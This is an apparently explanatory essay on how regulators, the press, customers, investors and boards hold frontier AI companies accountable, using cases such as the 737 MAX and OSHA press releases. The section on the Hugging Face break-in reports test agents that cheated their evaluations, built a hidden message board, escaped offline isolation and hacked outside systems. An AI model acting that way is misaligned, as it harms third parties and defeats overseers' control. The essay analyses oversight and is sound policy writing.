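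The accord set no deadlines, so officials and the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

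Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The January standards are internal, so each company can decide how demanding to make them.

The accord still has some value because it covers Meta and SpaceX, whose founders hold most of the votes and face few checks from their boards. It may also have more legal force than its signatories intended. A company that publicly promises an audit and never has one may be deceiving its customers, and Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that its safety promises were deceptive.

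Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would create federal rules and, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. California legislators introduced bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of frontier developers on the first day of their new session in December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the federal draft could conflict with some of these bills.

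### Anthropic's proposal for binding rules

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for something much stronger than the accord. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported disclosure laws when the risks were too uncertain for stricter laws. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that Mythos had made the risks clear enough for stricter ones. He compared frontier models to airliners, which have to pass technical tests, and thought governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards.

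Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out rules that would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An outside evaluator would review each company's conclusions, and fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue.

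One of several options Anthropic offers for stopping a dangerous model would let a government agency act if a company skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if the company's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, stop the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

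Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to go to court for each penalty and might not be allowed to act on its own opinion of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency might have no grounds for stopping a model that the evaluator had wrongly judged safe, even if the agency's own scientists disagreed. To keep companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

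Another weakness is that these penalties focus on deployment. The risk reports would cover dangerous models that a company uses internally, but it isn't clear that the agency could stop a training run or an internal test, which is where OpenAI's agents escaped.

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture". He thinks the company is using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow, so that start-ups and developers of open models can't compete. He also warns that "a DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would make developers wait for their models to be approved while Chinese companies faced no such limits.

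The charge of regulatory capture deserves serious attention because Anthropic would help shape rules that its rivals must follow. Amodei replies that his company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones. The thresholds support his claim, since a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt. A company just above the thresholds would have a stronger complaint, because it would face much the same paperwork as Google with far fewer lawyers.

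Sacks's queue would be a real danger if each model needed a licence before its release. Amodei's comparison with airliners suggests such a system, but Anthropic's detailed proposal doesn't require one. Companies would publish their assessments, and an evaluator would review them regularly. A release would go ahead unless the agency found a violation. This avoids the queue, but a dangerous model could be available for weeks before anyone stopped it, which might be too long if the model helps people make biological weapons.

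The point about China is harder to answer. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content, but those rules wouldn't do much to slow a Chinese company building a frontier model. The harm from a delay depends on how long it lasts and how far behind the competitors are. A country with a lead of several months would lose little from a two-week review but could lose its whole lead during a two-year licensing process.

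Regulators may also make mistakes. Amodei warns that they often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a fixed list of requirements could take up 95% of a company's compliance work while missing the biggest dangers. Just Security, which would accept more of that risk, proposes that governments license the largest training runs and that regulators test models and pause their deployment when their capabilities cross preset thresholds.

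### What inspections achieved in California's workplaces

It is usually hard to tell whether government inspections improve safety. Regulators tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes. Comparing injuries before and after a visit could therefore make a useless inspection look effective.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared the injury records and finances of 409 inspected businesses with those of 409 similar businesses that were eligible but not chosen.

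Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Employers probably didn't just stop reporting minor injuries, because that should have reduced the number of injuries by more than their cost. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales or made businesses more likely to close. They estimated that an average inspection saved employers and workers about $355,000 in injury costs over five years.

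This is good evidence that inspectors who can impose penalties can reduce harm without noticeably damaging business, and it weakens the claim that regulation necessarily destroys jobs. But these inspectors were looking for familiar hazards, such as unguarded machines, and they knew how to fix them. Injuries were also common enough to count. An AI inspector would be trying to prevent rare disasters with methods that experts still dispute, so the 9.4% figure is a poor guide to how much an AI inspection would achieve. The study is more relevant to ordinary precautions, such as isolating test systems from the internet or monitoring all of a company's agents.

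### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. It didn't ground Boeing's 737 MAX in time to prevent two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but employees misled the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. As a result, the manuals didn't mention MCAS. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed time in a simulator.

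The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Regulators do this because manufacturers have more engineers and know their products better. But those employees still worked for Boeing, and a congressional committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cited an internal survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash, when it estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China, the European Union and several other governments grounded the plane before the United States did.

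AI regulators would be even more tempted than the FAA to delegate, since they have fewer experts and the technology changes faster. SB 53 already leaves companies to assess their own models, and the White House accord relies heavily on their internal teams. Anthropic's proposal is less vulnerable to this problem because it would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. But an independent evaluator can still miss what a company hides, as the FAA's own officials did with MCAS.

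The order in which governments grounded the plane is also a reason not to leave everything to one regulator. If Congress overrides state laws and the federal agency then becomes too close to the companies, no state will be able to step in. Anthropic wants Congress to override state rules only if it passes a federal law at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. But with several regulators, a company might have to satisfy 50 states with different tests, and any one of them could delay a good product.

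### When the government wants fewer limits

Outside pressure can push a company to be less cautious. In 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety.

The Pentagon had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025, and the company's models were already running on classified networks. Anthropic allowed many military uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

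Officials said that if Anthropic refused, they might use a Korean War-era law to force it to supply its models, or declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that its models were essential and the other that they were dangerous. The company refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

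The Pentagon had a serious argument. It said it had no wish to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and that existing law and policy already governed autonomous weapons. It didn't want commanders to have to ask a company for permission during a crisis. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, saw the dispute as being about whether elected leaders or corporate executives should decide how the military operates. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. People who want outsiders to have more say over AI companies can't easily dismiss this argument, since an elected government represents far more people than a company's board does.

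Anthropic replied that today's models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law hadn't caught up with AI. In his June essay, Amodei points out that the government can legally buy data that Americans have shared with private companies, and that AI will make it much easier to analyse in bulk. A promise to stay within the law therefore offers less protection than it seems to. He wants Congress to close this loophole and to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country.

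The argument from democracy is strongest when a company tries to control military decisions that Congress has authorised, and weaker as a reason to punish a company for declining to sell something. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and OpenAI signed a deal within hours. Hegseth also spoke for only one part of the elected government. Congress hadn't voted to require companies to remove such limits, and courts could still decide whether the punishment was legal.

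In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The dispute is also relevant to how much power a safety regulator should have. An agency that can block a dangerous model could threaten to block a safe one because its developer had refused a military contract. Anthropic's legislative proposal, published three months after the judge's decision, would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would let companies challenge its decisions quickly in court. It would also bar the agency from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' test results or dangerous capabilities.

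## The public, the press, customers and investors

Customers, journalists and shareholders can't order an AI company to do anything, but they can make a decision do the company more harm than good. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, began sending local newspapers a press release about every employer it had fined heavily. A week after one release described widespread safety violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks stopped buying from the manufacturer, according to a research summary from the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. Starbucks had no authority over workplace safety, but it could act because it had heard about the violations and could buy from another supplier.

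### How publicity can change a decision

Publicity about an AI company works in much the same way. The company, an employee or a regulator discloses information, and someone else turns it into a comparison or story that ordinary people can follow. Customers, job applicants, investors or politicians then act on it, and executives have to realise why those people acted.

Journalists can publish information that a company would have kept private. OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it, and dropped the requirement only after reporters published the terms. California served its subpoena soon after the press reported on executives' emails.

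Customer pressure can fail in many ways. Disclosure laws now require companies to publish more about their models, but few people can tell from a system card whether a test of biological knowledge was hard enough to be informative. Customers who can tell may find that no rival product is safer. Customers also usually learn from repeated experience. A restaurant that makes people ill loses business while the harm is still limited, but there may be no earlier warning before a model helps someone start a pandemic, and many of the victims would not be customers of the company responsible.

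### The ChatGPT boycott

Customers reacted quickly when OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that people in the United States deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often the day after the announcement as the day before. Downloads fell by 13%. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store that weekend.

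On the Monday, Sam Altman contacted the Pentagon to rework part of the contract. According to Fortune, the new terms ruled out using OpenAI's technology on "commercially acquired" data about Americans, while the original had mentioned only private information. Buying such data is legal, so this was a real concession. OpenAI's staff were also protesting, but this is still one of the few cases in which a frontier company changed a specific decision within days of losing users.

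The boycott had three advantages that most safety disputes lack. The issue was easy to understand, a well-known competitor had just refused similar terms, and customers could switch in a few minutes. A dispute over whether OpenAI had tested a model's safeguards thoroughly enough would have none of these advantages.

It also did little lasting damage. By June, the boycott campaign QuitGPT was claiming 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, according to the trade site Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users, so OpenAI would lose less than 0.1% of them even if everyone kept their pledge. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market had fallen below half for the first time, but *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) attributes this to growing competition from Gemini, which is made by Google, a company that had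 also agreed to supply the military.

### What Americans want

Most Americans would like AI companies to be more careful. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

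In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that 86% of respondents wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation.

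The answers depend partly on the options that pollsters offer. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered a choice of several policies, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause may simply want more caution.

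Americans agree less about who should be in charge. In the institute's survey, people preferred international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists to AI companies. But in a poll of voters reported by Fox News, the technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Polls are therefore good evidence that the public wants someone to check AI companies, but they don't reliably show whom it would choose.

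### From opinion to influence

A worried person can pressure a company by not using its products, but many worried people use them anyway. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly, yet about one in four American adults used chatbots every day. An employee whose colleagues all use AI may not feel free to give it up, and one person's cancelled subscription won't make an accident less likely.

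It is also hard to influence AI policy by voting. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who wants stricter rules may not know which candidate would deliver them, and may care more about prices or health care. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He has kept to that policy although 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

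People with a lot of money at stake can make themselves heard more easily. Everything-PR reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for lighter AI regulation. A legislator who votes for independent safety standards will please most voters slightly, but might face an opponent with several million dollars of extra advertising.

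The public may have more influence over data centres, because these need land, power and often the approval of local officials who answer to residents. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. Such opposition could slow AI companies down, but it wouldn't make them more careful about what they train, since a company could satisfy residents by paying for its own power station.

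### How much weight public opinion deserves

People who would suffer from an accident have a strong claim to a say in whether a company takes the risk. Nobody else can decide for them how much danger to accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software. Executives' expertise doesn't settle the question, since they can know that a release carries a 1% risk without knowing whether 1% is acceptable.

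On the other hand, most people know little about how frontier models work, and they tend to notice harms that are vivid or affect them directly. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, compared with 21% who named job losses. A company that responded only to public pressure might focus on complaints about its chatbot's tone and neglect tests for biological weapons risks, because almost nobody would notice if those tests weren't done. The American public also estimated a lower chance of a major AI accident than experts did, so public opinion won't always push towards more caution.

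But it is reasonable to worry about an electricity bill, since a higher bill is certain and a pandemic is only possible. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. The public can reasonably decide how safe AI has to be, just as airline passengers can demand safe planes without understanding turbines. People who have examined a particular model should judge whether it is that safe. Current polls give only a vague idea of how safe the public wants AI to be, because pollsters ask whether people want safety "even if" it slows AI down, without saying by how much or what people would have to do without. Support for a data centre fell sharply once the question included a price, and support for slower AI might fall in the same way.

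### Grading the companies

Few customers will read nine safety frameworks, so several organisations read them and publish grades. Two of the most detailed recent comparisons are SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
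| --- | --- | --- |
| What it grades | 12 companies' written safety frameworks | Nine companies' wider safety practices |
| Method | 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power | 37 indicators, with grades averaged across seven experts |
| Best result | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Worst result | Cohere, 8% | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

The median framework in SaferAI's study scored 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven had nothing on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues say the low scores may be natural in such a young field, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their rules. But they calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.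 At least one company has already adopted each of those practices, which weakens the argument that better frameworks are impractical.

The study assesses what companies have promised, but a company with a modest framework could be more careful in practice than one with an impressive framework. The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of evidence, including test results, research and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). On these scores, a customer who left ChatGPT for Gemini because of safety would be moving to a slightly worse company. The best grade the institute gave for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe was a D+.

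Graders can be biased, like other outsiders. The institute wants tighter limits on AI, and its panel includes well-known critics of the companies. Its grades also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. In July, the index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, about two weeks before the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But the panel had also noticed a related weakness and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its use spread through the company.

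There is little sign that grades have changed safety decisions. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score after the company loosened its framework in 2024, and Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments. A *Los Angeles Times* article on Magzter reported that OpenAI shared the top grade of C+ with Anthropic in December 2025. OpenAI's grade fell to a C in July.

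Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grade. It rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework. But the institute points out that several companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have been responding to the law. Even if it was, the graders may have helped by giving regulators and Meta's safety staff a list of what was missing.

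### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Publicity has had large effects in other industries. The economist Matthew Johnson had an unusually good way to measure the effects of OSHA's press releases. The agency generally issued one only if an employer's penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. An employer penalized $41,000 is probably much like one penalized $39,000, but only the first would appear in the local newspaper. Johnson could therefore compare what later happened at other workplaces near each employer.

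An OSHA press release reduced violations by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the one it named. Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), gives the drop as 1.7 violations, which implies a fall from about 2.3 to 0.6. Fewer workers were injured as well. Johnson (2020) calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. OSHA's former director said company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

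But workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether Johnson measured strength by the share of workers in unions in each county or by whether state law restricted unions' power to collect fees. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity helps workers to demand changes and unions give them the power to insist.

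At AI companies, scarce skills can give researchers some of the bargaining power that unions gave these workers. A bad grade might therefore do more by making recruitment harder than by driving customers away, particularly if the company's researchers respect the graders. The comparison is limited, though, because OSHA had inspected the workplace, found violations of specific rules and imposed a fine. A C from a panel of experts is an opinion, which a company can dismiss much more easily. OSHA also named only the worst offenders, whereas no company stands out when all of them get mediocre grades.

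### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish between chemical companies. A company therefore got little credit for being careful and could be harmed by another company's carelessness.

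The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one for this, partly because competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

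King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with other chemical companies. They used a sample of about 1,500 companies and accounted for plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002). King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

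They also explain how a voluntary code can make matters worse. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the careless ones. Once every company has signed the same code, they look alike. After an accident, a company can also point to its signature as evidence that it was careful.

Frontier companies' safety frameworks share some of Responsible Care's features, since each company sets its own thresholds and mostly assesses itself. The White House accord could also make careful and careless signatories look the same. But AI companies publish more than Responsible Care's members had to, and graders can use this information to tell the companies apart. Their frameworks also differ a great deal, with scores from 8% to 34% in SaferAI's study.

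The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body gave the industry's code more force by twice passing findings from its power plant inspections to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered one shutdown. The chemical association eventually began to require outside certification too.

### Investors, lenders and insurers

Frontier companies need investors' money, and investors can see more than the public can. Large investors can question executives directly, and to go public, Anthropic had to publish a long prospectus describing its finances, governance and risks. But investors don't normally receive unredacted evaluations of a company's models, and they know much more about its revenue growth than about how well it monitors its agents.

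A diversified investor has a financial reason to care about harm to the rest of the economy. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of an AI company and 1% of every other listed company, and those other companies are worth $60 trillion. Releasing a model would add $50 billion to the AI company's value but carry a 1% chance of an accident that destroys a tenth of the other companies' value. The fund would gain $500 million from the release but have an expected loss of $600 million from an accident, so it should oppose the release. A founder whose whole fortune is in the AI company would favour it.

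Such a fund also has less interest in the race between AI companies. If it owns shares in both Google and Anthropic, it gains little when one takes customers from the other, and it would benefit if both slowed down to avoid an accident.

In practice, several things weaken this incentive. The fund has to believe in the 1% risk, because at 0.5% the release would be profitable for it. Clients usually judge fund managers against similar funds, so a crash that hurts every fund equally won't make any one manager look worse. Engaging with a company also takes time and money, while most of the benefit goes to other investors. Even if all the funds objected, founders could outvote them at most of the leading companies.

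Venture capital firms, which finance young companies, have stronger reasons to prefer speed. They typically keep about a fifth of their investors' profits without covering a share of the losses. They also have to sell their stakes within a limited number of years, so a delay can cost them money even if it makes the company safer. Like all shareholders, they can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Investors' best-known intervention in a frontier company was their effort to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

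Investors might care more about safety if safe companies were also better investments. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) cites a study of 52 listed American companies, which found that those with formal ways of being held to account for risks to society had steadier share prices. Steadier prices aren't necessarily higher, and the study is weak evidence that accountability caused the steadiness, because large, well-run companies may be more likely to have both.

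Lenders are more cautious than shareholders. A bank receives the same interest whether an AI company does well or spectacularly well, so it has little to gain from a gamble. It can also write conditions into a loan, such as regular outside audits. But its main concern is repayment, so a bank that finances a data centre may accept the risk of the AI company failing if it could then rent the building and chips to someone else.

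Insurers could be more useful because they have to put a price on the risk. Suppose a company wants $1 billion of cover against an accident that it thinks has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. An insurer who agrees will charge a little over $5 million a year, but one who thinks the chance is 2% will charge more than $20 million. The company then has an outside estimate of its risk that it can't simply ignore, from an insurer who will lose money if the estimate is too low. The company might lower the premium by letting the insurer inspect its safeguards.

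Insurance works best as a check on accidents that are common enough to leave records and small enough for an insurer to pay for. No claims records exist for an AI catastrophe, and one flaw in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers can respond by excluding such events or capping what they will pay. A company with $1 billion of cover would then pay no extra premium for the risk of causing $100 billion of damage, even though outsiders should worry about that risk most.

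### Meta's Oversight Board

Companies can also voluntarily give outsiders some formal power. Meta did so with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board has 21 members from around the world. Meta chose many of the original members, but the board now recruits its own. A founding member describes how the board works in the Just Security article.

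The board's decisions about individual posts are binding on Meta. When Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, the board overturned the removal and Meta restored the video. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta is free to reject. A board committee tracks what Meta does about each recommendation and publishes the results, which at least makes it harder for Meta to ignore one quietly.

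Meta is still the board's only funder, through an independent trust. The founding member says this hasn't compromised the board's independence, and she has publicly criticised Meta for moderating less content, though her criticism didn't stop the company. The board has real power over individual posts but can only advise Meta on the policy that applies to billions of them.

She thinks AI companies should create similar bodies with binding powers, members the company doesn't choose and funding from the whole industry. She also thinks these bodies should act before harm occurs, because one that only hears complaints would be too slow for AI. AI companies would be conceding much more than Meta did, since blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions and restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing. They would therefore have far more reason to limit such a body's powers when writing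 its rules.

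## When outside accountability improves decisions

Few of the checks on AI companies can do much alone. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 best shows how they work together, because it eventually involved the company's staff, a victim, competitors, evaluators, state prosecutors and a United Nations panel.

### The break-in by OpenAI's agents

From May to July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several models, including some it didn't plan to release. Some tests measured how well AI agents could hack, and OpenAI ran these with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended most agents to work alone and offline. But on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking others for a missing file. The agents turned the store into a message board, and within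 two weeks some had used it to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and others getting online. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to the board. They decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, but the response leaders didn't know what the agents had been using it for. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

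Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, says more than 1,200 agents were on the board and more than 700 joined the attack. Most had already got the answers to their test by cheating. They were trying to get past a second check they had read about online, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the attack gained them nothing.

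Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), although it didn't yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI says its staff received an alert on 19 July about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which led them to connect those agents to the attack the next day. But California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI found out from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

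Hugging Face knew far less about OpenAI's models than OpenAI did, but it may have had an easier judgement to make. Any intruder in its systems was a problem, whereas OpenAI's staff were watching a hacking test and expected agents to look for weaknesses. Hugging Face was also lucky that many of the attacking agents vanished partway through, probably because OpenAI had ended their tests without realising what the agents were doing. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading companies' models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests, so it had to use a model with public weights.

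Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching its test records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three break-ins by the next. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about three months before a competitor's disclosure prompted the search. Anthropic initially reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything, so companies can't rely on victims to raise the alarm. Meta later reported that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

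Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The groups had six days on site and no access to the internal model that led the attack, and OpenAI had failed to keep about a tenth of the agents' logs. METR (2026) credits OpenAI with supplying much fuller transcripts in mid-August. But that period excluded the weeks when OpenAI's staff missed the warnings, so the groups could investigate the agents' behaviour more closely than the company's decisions. OpenAI covered those weeks in its own report.

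State prosecutors could demand more. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, and California sued in November. Employees of several companies had published their "Pacing the Frontier" statement a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Without an order from any outsider, OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and delayed the release of its Astra model until early September.

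In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a study of the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity, but identifies a graver danger in training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. In a summary of the study, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The panel offered governments options from fields such as aviation, but made no recommendations.

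Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The panel did mention the security failures, and agents that cheat are a real technical problem. But the criticism matters for accountability because a technical failure mostly calls for more research, while a corporate failure calls for action by executives and courts. Both kinds of failure probably contributed here. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it hadn't been monitoring these tests.

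### When another check is worth having

Outsiders spread the news of this incident and helped explain it, but didn't prevent it. An extra check might have prevented it, though it would also have stopped some harmless tests. There is a simple rule for weighing these effects against each other.

Suppose a share p of a company's planned releases are bad, and each would cost society L. A new check stops a share c of the bad releases. It also wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones, each worth B. The average net gain per planned release is:

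pcL − (1 − p)fB

If p is 10%, c is 40%, L is 100, f is 10% and B is 20, the check prevents harm worth 4 and blocks benefits worth 1.8, for a net gain of 2.2. But c should count only bad releases that would otherwise have gone ahead. If the company's own staff already stop three-quarters of the releases the new check would catch, c falls to 10% and the check produces a net loss of 0.8. With the other figures unchanged, a new check is worth having only if c is above 18%.

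Short delays lose much less value than bans. Suppose a two-week hold reduces the value of a good release by 1, while a ban reduces it by 20. Even if the check held up every good release, the average loss would be 0.9, half the loss from blocking a tenth of them. But a hold prevents harm only if someone uses the time to find and fix the problem.

People can accept the rule and still disagree about a particular check. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and a check would stop 20% of the releases that lead to one and wrongly block 10% of the others. If 2% of releases would end in disaster, the check produces a net gain of about 2 per release, but if only 0.5% would, it produces a net loss of about 1. A company that underestimates its risks will therefore also underestimate the value of being checked. If the company decides whether it needs a check, that decision will rest mostly on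 the risk estimate the check is supposed to correct.

### Why different mistakes matter

Even the greatest expert adds little as a reviewer if they make the same mistakes as the company's staff. Suppose the staff would stop 60 of every 100 bad releases. An expert with similar training would stop those 60 and 10 more. A less expert reviewer would stop only 50, but if their mistakes were unrelated to the staff's, those 50 would include 20 of the 40 that the staff miss.

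The expert adds 10 and the other reviewer adds 20. With p, L, f and B as in the first example, hiring the expert loses 0.8 per release and hiring the other reviewer gains 0.2, even though the expert is better at spotting bad releases.

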